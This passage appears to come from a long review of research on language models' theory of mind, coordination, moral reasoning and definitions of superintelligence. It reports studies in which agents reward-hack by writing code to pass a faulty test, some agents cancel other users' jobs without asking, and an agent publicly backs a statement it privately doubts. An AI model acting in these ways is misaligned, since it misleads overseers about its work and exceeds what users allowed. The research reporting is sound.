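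By 2023, critics had shown that models could fail the false-belief task after small changes, such as making the containers transparent so that Sally can see where the marble is. Strachan and colleagues confirmed that GPT models did badly on such variants. They also gave the variants to 757 people, who failed on half of them. The models' failures are therefore weak evidence that they lack something people have.

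### Knowing a belief and using it

A model may correctly identify what someone believes without using that information to predict or judge their actions. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, each followed by three questions. In the story about Mary and the mouldy crisps, the questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable. The correct answers are that she doesn't know, so she will pay, and that paying is reasonable.

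| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored 15%, so it was consistently wrong, apparently because it judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. The third question is slightly ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea in one sense, but ambiguity doesn't explain the wrong answers to the second.

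In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, which is wrong because the neighbour doesn't know about the snake. Prompting it to reason step by step produced the same answer, because its reasoning described what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake.

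Reminding the model of its own answer to the first question helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o still got only 42% on judgement. For Claude, at least, much of the problem was that it didn't consider something it could already work out. This is still a practical weakness, because people don't give such reminders in ordinary conversation.

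Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked for ways to close the gap between recognising what characters know and applying it, using three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 29% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63%. Showing it an answered question from a related scenario raised that accuracy to 66% but lowered its score on judgement from 26% to 14%.

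Gu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same stories, and it scored 88% on knowledge, 39% on behaviour and 55% on judgement. The two studies' judgement scores differ by 29 points, probably because the teams obtained answers from the model in different ways. Both studies found a gap between knowing and predicting, but its size seems to depend on the method.

### Acting on what others believe

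Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the false-belief task round. Their model has to produce a belief, such as making Liam think that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is somewhere else. It does this by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms, so that they see some events and miss others. For each task, the researchers also wrote an ordinary story with questions about the same beliefs. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

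| Model | Answered all the questions | Produced all the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The first three models were much better at describing such situations than at creating them. GPT-5 was about equally good at both and was the only model to beat the human sample, 40 people recruited online who had passed two easy tasks of the same kind. These people's performance was not significantly different from Sonnet 4.5's.

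People, however, performed more consistently across settings such as a hotel and a military base. Their success rate typically varied by about one percentage point between settings, compared with about five for GPT-5. The setting doesn't affect the solution, so GPT-5 may have relied partly on familiar associations. Unlike real colleagues, the characters also go wherever the model sends them. Deception was harder than producing true beliefs for both models and people.

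Another test requires two players to think about each other. In Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues' *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), two copies of a model each have a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a chef and the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "house":

| Who knows the other's profession | Best choice | Reason |
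|---|---|---|
| Both | Herbs | It suits both professions |
| Only the chef | Spade | The gardener cannot guess that cooking matters |
| Neither | House | It is the only word unrelated to either profession |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the study, made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two cases. Most of the other models made it only 20% to 30% of the time in the second case. In the third, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Players usually failed here because they chose the word for their own profession. As in the mistake about Mary's crisps, the model treats its own knowledge as shared.

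Answering questions about others' beliefs and acting on those beliefs are separate skills, and a model can be weaker at either. *EnactToM*, a benchmark by Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), puts several agents in a simulated house, where each knows different things and can send only a few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task on all three attempts, though they correctly answered 45% of questions about one another's knowledge. Low scores on these tasks partly result from how they were made, because the program that wrote them worked mostly from examples that models had already failed. On the standard half, Gemini Pro completed 39% of tasks per attempt but passed the belief questions on only 28%.

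### Office politics

People at work usually hear about a conflict from someone involved in it. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) tests whether models can judge a third person's motives from such an account. In one case, a model correctly concluded that a user's new colleague was showing genuine respect. The user then wondered whether the colleague was trying to control the information she needed to lead. The model reversed its judgement and called the situation "a classic power dynamic in the making", although she had only described the same behaviour differently.

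Longer conversations helped at first, because users supplied more evidence. After about four turns, performance levelled off or got worse as the users' bias built up, and no model came close to the human baseline. An assistant that adopts the last speaker's interpretation would be little help in a dispute between two departments.

Models take account of power and reputation. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares what agents say in a group discussion with what they say off the record. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 publicly backed a climate statement that it privately thought unenforceable. It explained that its coalition could lose funding if it refused, since the Chair helped decide who received money. In another discussion, an agent noticed that a colleague was giving way for similar reasons.

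This is some evidence against Chace's claim that machines falter when incentives and coalitions matter. But the agents presumably learned who had influence from their instructions, whereas a new employee has to find out. Giving way to the Chair may also be politically sensible but make the agent less useful as an adviser, since anyone who asked for its honest view of the statement would have wanted to hear its private view.

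### Irony, hints and politeness

Chace also says that machines cannot handle sarcasm. This was already too strong as a general claim, because GPT-4 had scored higher on irony and hints than Strachan and colleagues' human samples of about 50 people each. A typical hint is to remark that a room is hot in the hope that someone will open the window.

Models do worse when they have to work out what a speaker feels. *CEI* (2026) presents 300 scenarios in which the meaning depends on context and on who has power over whom. Seven models identified the intended emotion 25% of the time. The human figure of 54% is not directly comparable, because it measures majority agreement between annotators rather than accuracy. It also shows that people often disagree about what a speaker feels, so a model that misses the official answer may still have understood the speaker.

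Politeness is even harder to score because the right answer varies between cultures. The Iranian custom of taarof may require a guest to refuse an offer he intends to accept, and the host to insist. Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested five leading models on the custom in 2025. Where taarof applied, the models' accuracy was 40% to 48% below that of native speakers. Replies that were polite by ordinary standards often broke the custom, which supports Chace's view that fluent machines can miss local rules. Prompts in Persian improved the results, so the English answers understated the models' ability to follow the custom.

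### Persuasion and negotiation

In a persuasion study that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where one side did better (95% confidence interval about 56% to 72%). Without that information, its advantage over people was not statistically significant.

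A much larger study the same year, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, points to a different cause. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model can evidently persuade people by producing many plausible claims, without much insight into what a particular listener believes, so success at persuasion is only weak evidence of theory of mind.

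Negotiators have to estimate what the other side will accept. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which AI agents, using prompts written by the contestants, conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Warmth and dominance have much the same effects among human negotiators. The agents negotiated only with one another, however, so the competition did not test how well they would do against a human.

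### Nine agents and two services

An agent can reason well by itself and still contribute to a poor result. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each send a job to service A or service B. A can complete six jobs and B two. If N agents choose A, then:

completed jobs = min(N, 6) + min(9 − N, 2)

The agents learn that A, which had not been working, has just completed a job. If they all choose A, they complete six jobs and leave B idle. They can complete the maximum of eight only if two or three choose B. They cannot see one another's choices and have the same information, so they have no way to decide who should go where. But if each chose A with a probability of 0.81, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average.

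To see this, an agent has to realise that the others are probably thinking the same thing. These agents didn't know the capacities, so they couldn't have calculated the best probability, but they could have suspected that A would be crowded.

### Problems that belong to nobody

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

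No program could do both. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

Whoever writes the program has to choose between patients and the budget, and teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught by a team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program with Claude Mythos Preview, and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7.

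Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it missed patients, and when they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models tested, single agents' programs caught 24 points more cases than teams' programs, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. This statistical association does not prove the cause, and it was weaker on a second task, recommending news articles.

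Some changes to the team helped much more than others:

| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15 |
| One programmer is responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26 |
| Safety document and responsible programmer | 32 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. A reviewer that checks one module at a time can approve all eight and still miss a fault in the whole system.

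Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap between team and single agent on sepsis and the smallest, 3 points, on news. A model's teamwork on a task is therefore hard to predict from how well it works alone or from its teamwork on another task. The study covers only Claude models and includes no human teams, which would be a useful comparison because psychologists first described diffusion of responsibility in people.

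### One agent each

The programmers at least had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent a different user and had them share something limited. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everybody. For Claude Opus 5, the results as a percentage of the best possible outcome were:

| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per user |
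|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The comparison favours the coordinator because it sees every request in one place, but missing information doesn't explain all of the teams' failures. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed to book a clinic patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5's agents also succeeded less often when they could message one another (70%) than when they could not (81%), though both groups shared the patients' notes.

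The causes varied by task. In the computing budget task, many agents did nothing as teams grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, which Opus 5 never did. In the meal and travel tasks, agents often completed an order before reading a message that would have changed it.

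Fixes aimed at these specific failures improved results. In the clinic, giving every agent three instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Agents were told to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The agents could evidently do the work once they shared a procedure. In the meal and travel tasks, the researchers reran orders that Opus 5's teams had got wrong. The teams met the request in 46% of reruns with no changes, and in 73% when agents were prevented from checking out with unread messages.

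### Cheating that spreads

Groups can also teach their members bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test.

Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

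One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, which suggests that agents also learned a method from the record. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Early warnings worked best. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule before the system had judged the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem but did not carry over to the second, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

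Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Testing each model alone would have shown only a small difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and Luna.

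## Normative reasoning and accountability

In Vaid's experiments on cheating, GPT-5.6 Luna often cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Luna might still have explained very well why cheating is wrong. Giving such explanations is part of normative reasoning, which means working out and justifying what one should do when duties or rules conflict. Chace wrote in Forbes that people weigh fairness, harm, duties and consent, and defend their decisions with reasons others can review. He thinks machines "wobble" when principles conflict and can't stay consistent from one case to the next.

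### A secret about a bus driver

Suppose Ana has promised her friend Ben that she would keep his medical condition secret. Ben then tells her that he has blacked out twice this month. He drives a school bus and refuses to stop driving it. Should Ana tell his employer?

An examiner could test four different things with this case:

| What the examiner tests | How | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing a community's norms | Ask what most people in Ana's town would expect of her | An accurate prediction, whether or not the model agrees with them |
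| Reaching an acceptable verdict | Ask whether she should tell | Yes, unless Ben reports himself at once |
| Giving reasons that bear on the case | Ask why | A blackout at the wheel could kill children. The promise still counts, so Ben should get the chance to report himself first |
| Being disposed to act on those reasons | Put the model in Ana's position, with access to email | It warns Ben, then the employer |

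A system can succeed at one of these and fail at another. An anthropologist can describe norms she rejects, and tossing a coin between two options produces the right verdict half the time. A hypocrite can correctly explain why Ana should speak up, then keep quiet when he is in the same position.

Knowing norms, reaching verdicts and giving reasons are capabilities, because a system that lacks them will fail even when it tries. The disposition to act on norms is a propensity, or tendency, rather than an ability, so Burnell and colleagues set aside alignment with human values. Their taxonomy doesn't separate the two completely, since its definition of social skills includes the ability to act according to social norms. An examiner can distinguish them by instructing a system to follow a norm. If the system follows it only when instructed, it has the ability but not the tendency.

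The same distinction matters when a model refuses to answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes declined to judge a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences. They answered when the researchers then sent a standard request to choose one of the options, so it would have been a mistake to score the refusals as failures of moral reasoning.

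Knowing a community's norms is the easiest of the three capabilities to check, because researchers can survey the community. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) covers a study in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other nations. A model with this weakness could reason well about Ana's duties and still misjudge how her neighbours would react.

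### Changing the case and checking the answer

Most dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers often change a case and check whether the model's advice changes when it should.

| Change to Ana's case | What a consistent adviser does |
|---|---|
| The bus is blue instead of yellow | Gives the same advice |
| The question becomes "Should Ana keep the secret?" | Gives the same advice, so "yes" becomes "no" |
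| Ben has given up driving | Changes the advice, because the promise now matters more than the risk |

Examiners need to test both relevant and irrelevant changes to a case. A model that always recommends telling would pass the first two checks, where the answer should stay the same, but fail the last, where it should change. A model that changes its answer whenever any detail changes would pass only the last.

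The reworded question also gives a measure of bias. Suppose a model answers "no" 60% of the time to each wording. It then recommends telling in 40% of its answers to "Should Ana tell?" and 60% of its answers to "Should Ana keep the secret?". The wording alone causes this 20-percentage-point gap.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) measured how much wording changed the answers of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They gave the models and 491 people everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The gap between wordings averaged 4.6 points for the people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. So the models were about two to seven times as sensitive to the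 wording.

The models also favoured doing nothing. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. People prefer inaction in many moral dilemmas too, but less strongly than these models did.

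The last of the four studies traced the biases to a stage of training by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The chatbot version had both biases. A version with only its initial training on text had neither, nor did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. A lack of general ability therefore can't fully explain the biases. Training meant to make the model behave well seems to have made its advice less consistent.

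In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about what models value did not hold up.

### Can a model rank wrongs?

Weighing principles against one another should produce a ranking. Suppose a military planner says that distressing civilian onlookers is worse than damaging an ally's tanks, that damaging the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than distressing the onlookers. The planner might justify each judgement persuasively, but no ranking of the three wrongs is consistent with all three judgements.

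In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in five models. The models read pairs of short descriptions, each showing a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical safety, and chose the worse violation. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

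In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more frequent choices fitted a single ranking. This is much better than it sounds. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, the chance that the results would fit some ranking is:

7! / 2²¹ = 5,040 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.24%

The models' choices therefore had a good deal of structure, but it was often weak. The model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Allowing for switching between several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues do for preferences in general, accounted for only 13 sets.

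The structure was also unstable. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This criterion is strict, because swapping two neighbouring principles counts as a change, but some changes were large. In one comparison, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least serious in the other.

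When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear and very similar moral hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Someone who saw only the averages would have credited these models with values they never consistently applied.

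The same problem makes it hard to compare models with people. Earlier research found that people's moral choices generally fit a ranking, but researchers have to pool many answers to estimate how likely a person is to make each choice, and pooling made the models look consistent too. People also reverse their moral choices when the order or framing changes. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the experiment tested snap judgements.

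### Noticing what matters

More encouraging results come from Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated the cases with distractions, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. Another model converted each feature into a vector, a long row of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared the vectors a and b from the two lists:

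similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|)

On a scale where identical meanings score 1, the lists from clean and distracted cases had average similarities of 0.80 to 0.86, while a model's lists for two unrelated cases typically scored about 0.6. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but apparently not what the features were about. As a check, the researchers tested a tiny model with half a billion weights, and several of its results were no better than those for unrelated cases.

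Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could achieve perfect stability by writing "trust, harm and honesty" every time. Such a model would also give identical lists for unrelated cases, but the eight models' lists differed, so their answers evidently depended on the case. The experiment didn't test the effect of changing just one relevant fact, such as whether Ben still drives, so it can't show whether a model would detect such a change.

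A model that notices the morally relevant features of a case may still give an unstable verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites research by Shaw and colleagues in which emotional distractions shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues took their emotional stories from that research. The two teams may have tested different models, but their results are compatible, because a sad story could change how much weight a model gives each consideration without changing which considerations it lists.

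Chace's word "wobble" was therefore a fair description of the models available when he wrote. In the best direct comparison with people, Cheung and colleagues found the models clearly less consistent. Those models date from 2024, so the study is weaker evidence about models in late 2026. GPT-5.2 was steadier than its rivals but still changed its ranking in half of its comparisons. None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026 and a group of people on the same items, with time to think.

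### Grading the reasons

People tend to like the reasons models give. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations more highly than those written by people, without knowing who wrote them. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people considered a model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's.

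Such ratings may reflect GPT-4's fluent writing rather than better reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the 2024 study, points out that undergraduates wrote the human answers and that the study compared only ten pairs.

*MoReBench* (2025) grades answers to moral cases with checklists rather than general impressions. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. For Ana's case, one criterion might be that the answer mentions the danger to the children, and another that it explains why this danger outweighs the promise. Some criteria describe faults to avoid, such as advising something illegal. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and more important criteria count more toward the score.

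The checklists are meant to reward good reasoning whichever conclusion it supports. To test this, experts wrote high-quality answers defending opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two groups of answers scored about the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Since even these answers scored far below the maximum, a low score need not mean poor reasoning.

Across 14 models, the written reasoning met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those about integrating conflicting considerations, which is close to what Chace means by handling a collision of principles. Gemini 2.5 Pro met just 26.9% of the integration criteria, although it excelled at mathematics and programming.

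Zhu and Lazar think the checklists understate what models can do. Under the benchmark's rules, a criterion should describe something most good answers would include, but Zhu and Lazar judged 44% of the criteria too specific. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. When models wrote their own checklists, the best covered 89% of what the philosophers had included.

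However, GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. Easier criteria would presumably have raised a human's score too. Small models also did suspiciously well. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9. A test that gives these two models nearly the same score probably measures whether a model mentions the usual considerations, which is much easier than weighing them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checklists can't establish whether a recommendation follows logically from the analysis.

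Another skill is knowing what to ask. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists five parts of moral competence: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising missing information. A good adviser might ask Ana whether a doctor has seen Ben since the blackouts. An adviser who discusses promises and consequences without asking this could satisfy most of a checklist but miss the fact the decision depends on.

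In a 2026 *Nature* proposal led by Google DeepMind, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which requires producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They identify three obstacles to testing for competence. One is the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as a model imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Chace makes much the same accusation with the phrase "polite parroting". The other two, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, are that moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations and that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives.

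Switching perspectives is not always a fault. Haas and colleagues argue that a model with users all over the world should accommodate more than one set of moral commitments. A model may reasonably give a Catholic hospital and a secular one different advice if it can explain what the difference depends on, but it should not change its advice to Ana because the options appeared in a different order.

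### Does intelligence bring good values?

A system that reasons well about morality might still not have moral goals. In 2012, Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could excel at all three with the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might even give flawless moral advice if that helped it get more metal for paperclips.

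The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Some acts are wrong regardless of what anyone wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover which acts these are.
3. Anyone who sincerely believes that an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it.

If all three premises are true, a machine can't become extremely intelligent and remain entirely indifferent to morality. Bostrom's supporters mainly need to reject the third. They can point to people who seem to know they are doing wrong and not to mind. A defender of the premise can reply that such people know only what others call wrong. Even if the premise is true, "some motivation" may be too little to outweigh a strong desire to make paperclips.

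The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon question Bostrom's definition of intelligence. They argue that general intelligence, as people usually understand it, includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, and that a machine with this ability might conclude that paperclips aren't worth making. The usual answer is that an agent has to evaluate its goals by some standard, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, reflection will confirm the goal.

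Today's models can't settle what is possible in principle, but they give some idea of how closely the two go together in practice. Models' scores on *MoReBench* barely correlated with their results in mathematics, programming, general reasoning or user preference (correlations were between −0.25 and 0.22). This suggests that moral reasoning develops separately from other abilities, but the evidence is weak. All the models were fairly capable, which makes correlations harder to detect, and some small models may have scored well only because they wrote out more of their reasoning. The Llama experiment is more informative about propensities, because further training changed which option a model favoured without obviously changing its intelligence.

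The dispute affects whether good values belong on a list of requirements for superintelligence. If good values come with intelligence, an indifferent machine must lack some part of intelligence, and testing its values would be one way to detect that. If Bostrom is right, a machine could meet every cognitive requirement and still be dangerous. A list that included good values would then wrongly exclude that machine, and people who relied on the list might underestimate it.

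Moral reasoning belongs on the list under both Chace's definition and Bostrom's. Chace's covers it because working out what Ana should do and defending the answer is a cognitive task that adults can perform. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom and social skills, which would be hard to have without understanding what people owe one another. *MoReBench* and the other tests described here measure parts of this ability, but none of them shows what a model would do in Ana's place.

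### Who can owe an obligation

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also describes a stronger sense of moral competence that requires motivation, concern for others and responsibility. Responsibility is part of the last item on Chace's list, institutional and legal agency. He says people make credible commitments and accept responsibility, while institutions keep track of what people did and apply sanctions.

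To accept an obligation, a system has to understand and remember what it agreed to, but it also needs a status that other people confer. Intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for legal agency. A clever 17-year-old may understand a loan agreement better than her parents do, but in many countries a lender can't fully hold her to it until she turns 18. A company has no mind of its own, yet it can own property, sign contracts and pay fines.

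Sanctions are also hard to apply to AI agents. A fine works only if the offender has money, and a bad reputation works only if others can recognise the offender next time. An AI agent usually owns nothing, and because one model serves many conversations at once, it isn't obvious what a court would be punishing. Deleting one copy would leave the others unaffected, and the threat of deletion wouldn't deter a model that doesn't mind being deleted.

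In 2026, the law generally treats an AI agent as a tool of the person or company that uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states adopted long ago, software can form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. The contract binds the people or companies the software acts for, not the software. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

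In a Canadian case from the same year, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. If a human employee had given the advice, the airline would probably still have had to pay, but it could also have disciplined the employee.

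Giving an agent responsibility can be useful even if nobody can punish it. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped Srinivasan and colleagues' programming teams, although that agent faced no penalty for failing. An examiner could test the ability to take responsibility over a longer period by giving a system a commitment, tempting it to break the commitment some weeks later, and checking whether it keeps its word or gives fair warning that it can't. Passing would justify trusting the system with more work, whatever its legal status.

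## What superintelligence requires beyond matching humans

A machine that kept its commitments and had every other capability described so far would match people but not necessarily surpass them. Superintelligence in the usual sense requires surpassing them, and someone has to decide by how much.

### One median adult or a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system about as intelligent as one person, performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their rough threshold for ASI is the work of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. If there were 20,000 experts, it would have to surpass 200,000 person-years of work in one year.

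Genewein and colleagues chose an old date because people perform better with better tools. Experts who could use any technology might spend the first few years building an ASI and then let it solve the problem. They also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of people no longer improves its results. They decided against it, partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, even though people would still have to judge which results are worth having.

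A system that matched but did not exceed experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between the two levels. What Chace calls superintelligence would be either an AGI or one of these in-between systems, depending on which adults he means.

Nobody could run the contest with the experts, but past events are sometimes a rough substitute. Mathematicians had 80 years to disprove Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in a plane before an OpenAI model did it in May 2026. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the mathematicians were not working as one team, and anyone who believed the conjecture had little reason to look for a disproof. It also covers only one problem, while superintelligence would have to outperform the experts on virtually all of them.

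### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that grow as computers improve. Each multiplies something people can already do:

| Advantage | What it multiplies | Where it does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading and writing: a model can take in several books in seconds | Facts nobody has recorded; patients and customers who reply at their own pace |
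| Processing speed | Reasoning and planning: more options examined before each decision | Waiting for an experiment or a harvest |
| Working memory | Keeping many causes and constraints in mind at once | Knowing which of them matter |
| Substrate independence (moving to another computer) | Lasting memory and long projects, since the system can outlive its hardware | The quality of an answer, which is the same on the new machine |
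| Lossless copying | Any skill, since one expert system can become thousands | Mistakes, which every copy inherits |
| Shared experience | Learning, since every copy can use what happened to one | Skills that require making the choices oneself |

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at about two billion cycles a second, according to a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. This is a ratio of ten million, but it doesn't mean that a machine thinks ten million times faster, because the brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working in parallel.

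Even unlimited thinking speed might not be enough to meet the standard for ASI. Suppose a ten-year project to develop a drug takes six years of thinking and four years of waiting for trials. Thinking a thousand times faster reduces the six years to about two days, but the project still takes four years. To finish in one year, the machine would have to run more trials in parallel or use fewer of them. That depends on choosing experiments well, which people can already do to some extent.

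More working memory is also less useful than it sounds. People can hold four or five chunks of information in mind, and Bostrom warns that comparing this directly with a computer's memory chips would be misleading. One difficulty is that the number of combinations grows quickly. Five items form 10 pairs and 120 possible orders, while twenty form 190 pairs and about 2.4 quintillion orders. Trying every order would take too long, so a mind needs to know what to ignore. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, suspects that this is why human working memory is so small.

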